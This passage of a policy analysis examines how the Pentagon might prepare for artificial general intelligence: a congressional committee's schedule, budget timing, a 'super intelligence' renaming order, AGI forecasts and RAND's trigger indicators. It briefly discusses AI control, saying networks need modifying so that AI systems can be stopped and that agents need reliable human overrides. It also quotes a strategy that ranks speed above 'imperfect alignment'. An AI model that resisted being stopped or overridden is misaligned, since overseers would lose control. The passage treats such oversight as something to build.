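- work out how advanced AI would affect military networks and future commanders;
- draw up a strategy with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals;
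- develop defences against rivals' use of advanced AI.

This is a broader question than JASON had to answer, and the members have the rank to act on their conclusions. Oddly, the named members do not include the under secretary for policy, who prepares the Defense Planning Guidance, or the director of the office that reviews the services' five-year plans. The deputy secretary, who manages the whole budget process, can make up for both absences if he takes an interest.

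The committee's dates fit one budget cycle:

| Date | Committee | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Deadline for creating it | Work on fiscal 2028 is under way |
| December 2026 | Final weeks before the report | The fiscal 2028 package goes to the White House |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress due | The services are preparing their fiscal 2029 plans |
| December 2027 | Committee closes on the 31st | The fiscal 2029 package goes to the White House |
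| October 2028 | No longer exists | Fiscal 2029 money arrives, if Congress is on time |

A report in January will come too late for fiscal 2028 but early enough for the plan covering fiscal 2029 to 2033. Its writers will have disbanded before Congress sees that plan, so somebody else will have to defend any funding they recommend.

There is no public record of the committee meeting. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found none up to 30 June for *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, and none seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee's creation or meetings, so the committee may have met privately. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans.

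Even on schedule, the committee would meet only three or four times before its report is due in January. Four two-hour meetings would total one working day. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law provides no dedicated staff or budget, and that busy members may send subordinates who lack the power to settle hard questions. They still think the committee could get the Pentagon to do planning it would otherwise neglect, as earlier committees did for software and autonomous systems. The report should show whether anyone worked on the subject between meetings.

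### New names, and new money, staff or authority

On 29 September 2026, while the committee was out of public view, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

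For now the new term, "super intelligence", covers exactly what the law already called AI. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the existing definition, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. In federal documents the term therefore includes software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. In December, Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some agencies were still writing "AI".

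On 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, as saying that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". The announcement also promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the new name marks no technical milestone. The office's website now lists only two leaders, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled.

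GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress's auditors published on 14 October, provides better evidence of a staff shortage. It examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy of "responsible AI", meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and lawful. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the main figures. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan were incomplete by April. A council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

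These posts are for overseeing AI in general, and the division may have hired people since February. But its staff do the work that the AGI committee will need most, such as testing whether a system behaves as intended. The office has also lost some standing. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering.

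| Change | Money | Staff | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535, December 2025 | None set aside | None of its own | Senior officials must meet and report |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 2026 | None announced | None announced | Agencies must change their wording; the legal definition stays |
| Super Intelligence Office, November 2026 | None announced | None announced; senior posts reportedly empty | None announced; the office moved down a level in 2025 |

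Outside the Pentagon, authority may have shifted. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of AI policy at the White House in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter that month, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Neither step gives a military service money to prepare for AGI.

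The new vocabulary will make the budget harder to read, as the word "nanotechnology" did. Spending labelled "super intelligence" could double because the forces bought more command-and-control software, such as the Maven Smart System, even if nobody was preparing for a machine that could do most human work.

### Forecasts and the October 2028 money

A new budget line proposed in December 2026 would get its first money in October 2028, 22 months later. Several forecasts put AGI, or something like it, before that date or soon afterwards.

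On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article from Nextgov/FCW, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, had put superintelligence most of a decade away, but his *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) gives a much earlier date.

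The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation, meaning he thought it as likely to come before that year as after it.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Compared with the fiscal 2029 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | At least nine months before the money |
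| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Around the time the money arrives |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Before the plan is halfway through |
| Erdil | AI surpasses every human expert after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | About 20 per cent chance before 2029 | No more than three months after the money |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | More than six years after the plan ends |

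Erdil's two figures show how much a planner can miss by asking only for a date. Under the halving-and-doubling assumption used earlier for expert forecasts, a median of 2040 implies only a 3 or 4 per cent chance of arrival before 2029. Erdil's own estimate for a related event is about 20 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the difference between the events, since full automation also requires companies to adopt the technology and perhaps to build many robots. Even so, a planner who left AGI out of the fiscal 2029 plan because of the 2040 median would be ignoring an event to which Erdil, the sceptic in this group, gives about a one-in-five chance.

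None of these dates deserves much confidence. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues gave specific AGI dates a low rating, and these forecasters may share the same errors. The dates could also be too late. In 2022, forecasters gave AI little chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so that year.

Most of these forecasts therefore put AGI inside the planning horizon, and Erdil's gives it a substantial chance of falling there. The lead-time test is more worrying because, if the fast forecasts are right, a programme that waits for its own budget line will start after AGI has arrived. Useful preparation before October 2028 has to use existing staff, existing budget lines or money that Congress adds.

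### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that planners can check without accepting any predicted date for artificial general intelligence. Two examples are AI completing multiweek software projects autonomously and AI automating more than half of AI research. The review's table of AI abilities is no longer reliable for judging whether either has happened, because newer models have surpassed the abilities it lists.

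AI has already done software work on the scale of the first trigger. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of a software tool into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports a rewrite at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of it estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two to do the same work.

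Engineers supervised both projects, so a strict reader could say neither was autonomous. A rewrite is also easier to check than a new product, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

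The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would grade its employees' work. No model met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI has passed the first trigger for well-specified projects with some supervision, but not yet for software or research work in general.

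The second trigger is much harder to check. Companies do not publish a reliable measure of how much of their research AI performs, and "half" could refer to hours, experiments, code or results. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but people may still choose which experiments to run. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluator METR used OpenAI's data to calculate how fast the company's base models were getting better at predicting text. By the standard measure, the models' prediction errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Research done by AI might explain this, but so might better ideas from human researchers.

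A planner should treat the first trigger as close enough to justify a review now, because agreeing on what "autonomously" means could take longer than the remaining technical progress. The second trigger needs a definition and a source of data. Officials could require each major AI supplier, as a condition of its contract, to report what share of its research tasks AI completes without a person redoing the work. The answers would be imperfect, but officials could compare them from one quarter to the next.

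### The case for dedicated attention

Urgent work on existing AI tends to displace work on what comes next. The responsible AI council stopped meeting for months while its organisers handled more pressing business. GAO reports that the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. Each has users who want help now. An official whose only job is to prepare for more advanced AI would at least not have to help those users.

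The rules for existing AI could also miss the systems that matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists five sections in the act's AI part. Four of them cover data centres, a ban on certain foreign systems, a team to assess AI models, and isolated computing environments for experiments. The assessment team must examine the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" excludes anything with fewer than 500 users a year and anything used only for research. That definition could exclude the first very capable system, which might have only 50 users in one laboratory.

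Some preparations also take a long time. Commanders need rules for when an AI system may act without approval, and engineers have to modify existing networks so that the system can be stopped. In 2017 JASON found that methods of checking AI agents were immature. Nine years later, nearly half the tasks in the Pentagon's own plan were unfinished. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. Basumallik and colleagues quote its slogan, "speed wins", and its judgement that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its users'. A small group with no deadline for fielding software would be better placed to say when that judgement had become wrong.

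### The case for working on existing AI

The first argument against an AGI unit is that it would compete for scarce staff. A ten-person unit would cost about $2.5 million a year at the salaries assumed in the earlier example, which is trivial for the Pentagon. But the responsible AI division could not fill seven posts, and an AGI unit would need many of the same specialists. If it recruited two of the division's three staff, the division would have one person left to check the AI the Pentagon already uses in war.

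The Pentagon may also learn more about AGI from using current systems than from studying future ones. AGI is likely to reach the armed forces as a better version of software they already buy. An organisation that can test a model, train people to use it and replace it within weeks will be better prepared for the next one. JASON argued similarly in 2017, urging the Pentagon to become a "smart buyer" of AI. It considered AGI "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defence, though that judgement now needs revising.

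A government programme to build AGI looks harder to defend. Companies already have the engineers, data and computers, so a separate military effort would probably start behind and take staff from them. The main reason to consider one is dependence on suppliers. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026. Buying from several companies is a much cheaper protection against that than a second Manhattan Project, although it would fail if one company got far ahead of the others.

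### A decision for 2027

Much of the disagreement disappears when the proposal is small. Better tests for AI agents, and reliable ways for people to override them, would help with today's software as well as with AGI. The Pentagon could fund such work within weeks as seed projects from existing research lines. The work would be worth doing even if Erdil's later date proved correct.

A unit of ten analysts is also a reasonable bet if it hires from outside and leaves the existing division alone. Suppose a planner distrusts every forecast and gives AGI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Five years of the unit would cost $12.5 million, so it would pay for itself if its preparations were worth more than $125 million if AGI arrived. The Pentagon spends that much in about 65 minutes at its fiscal 2026 budget. This calculation doesn't show whether the unit would do good work,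 but the threshold is low enough that the unit could fall well short of expectations and still justify its cost.

The case for a larger programme depends on evidence that planners could collect during 2027. They could reserve a place for the programme in the fiscal 2029 plan now and decide on its size in the autumn, before the package goes to the White House. By then they will almost be able to check the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, and they will know whether two or three more generations of models have met the first trigger on new projects as well as rewrites.

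RAND's method for deciding whether to wait also favours a small start. There will probably be some warning before AGI, since companies advertise their progress. But a service that has to write rules, hire specialists and change its networks is unlikely to finish in the months between a clear signal and AGI's arrival, so under this method it should act now.

The committee's report is the obvious place to assign this work. It would need to name a responsible official, define AGI, choose signposts and identify an existing budget line to fund the work. If it does none of these things, the services will probably not request AGI preparations in their fiscal 2029 plans. The next chance to create a budget line would then be fiscal 2030, with money available in October 2029 at the earliest.
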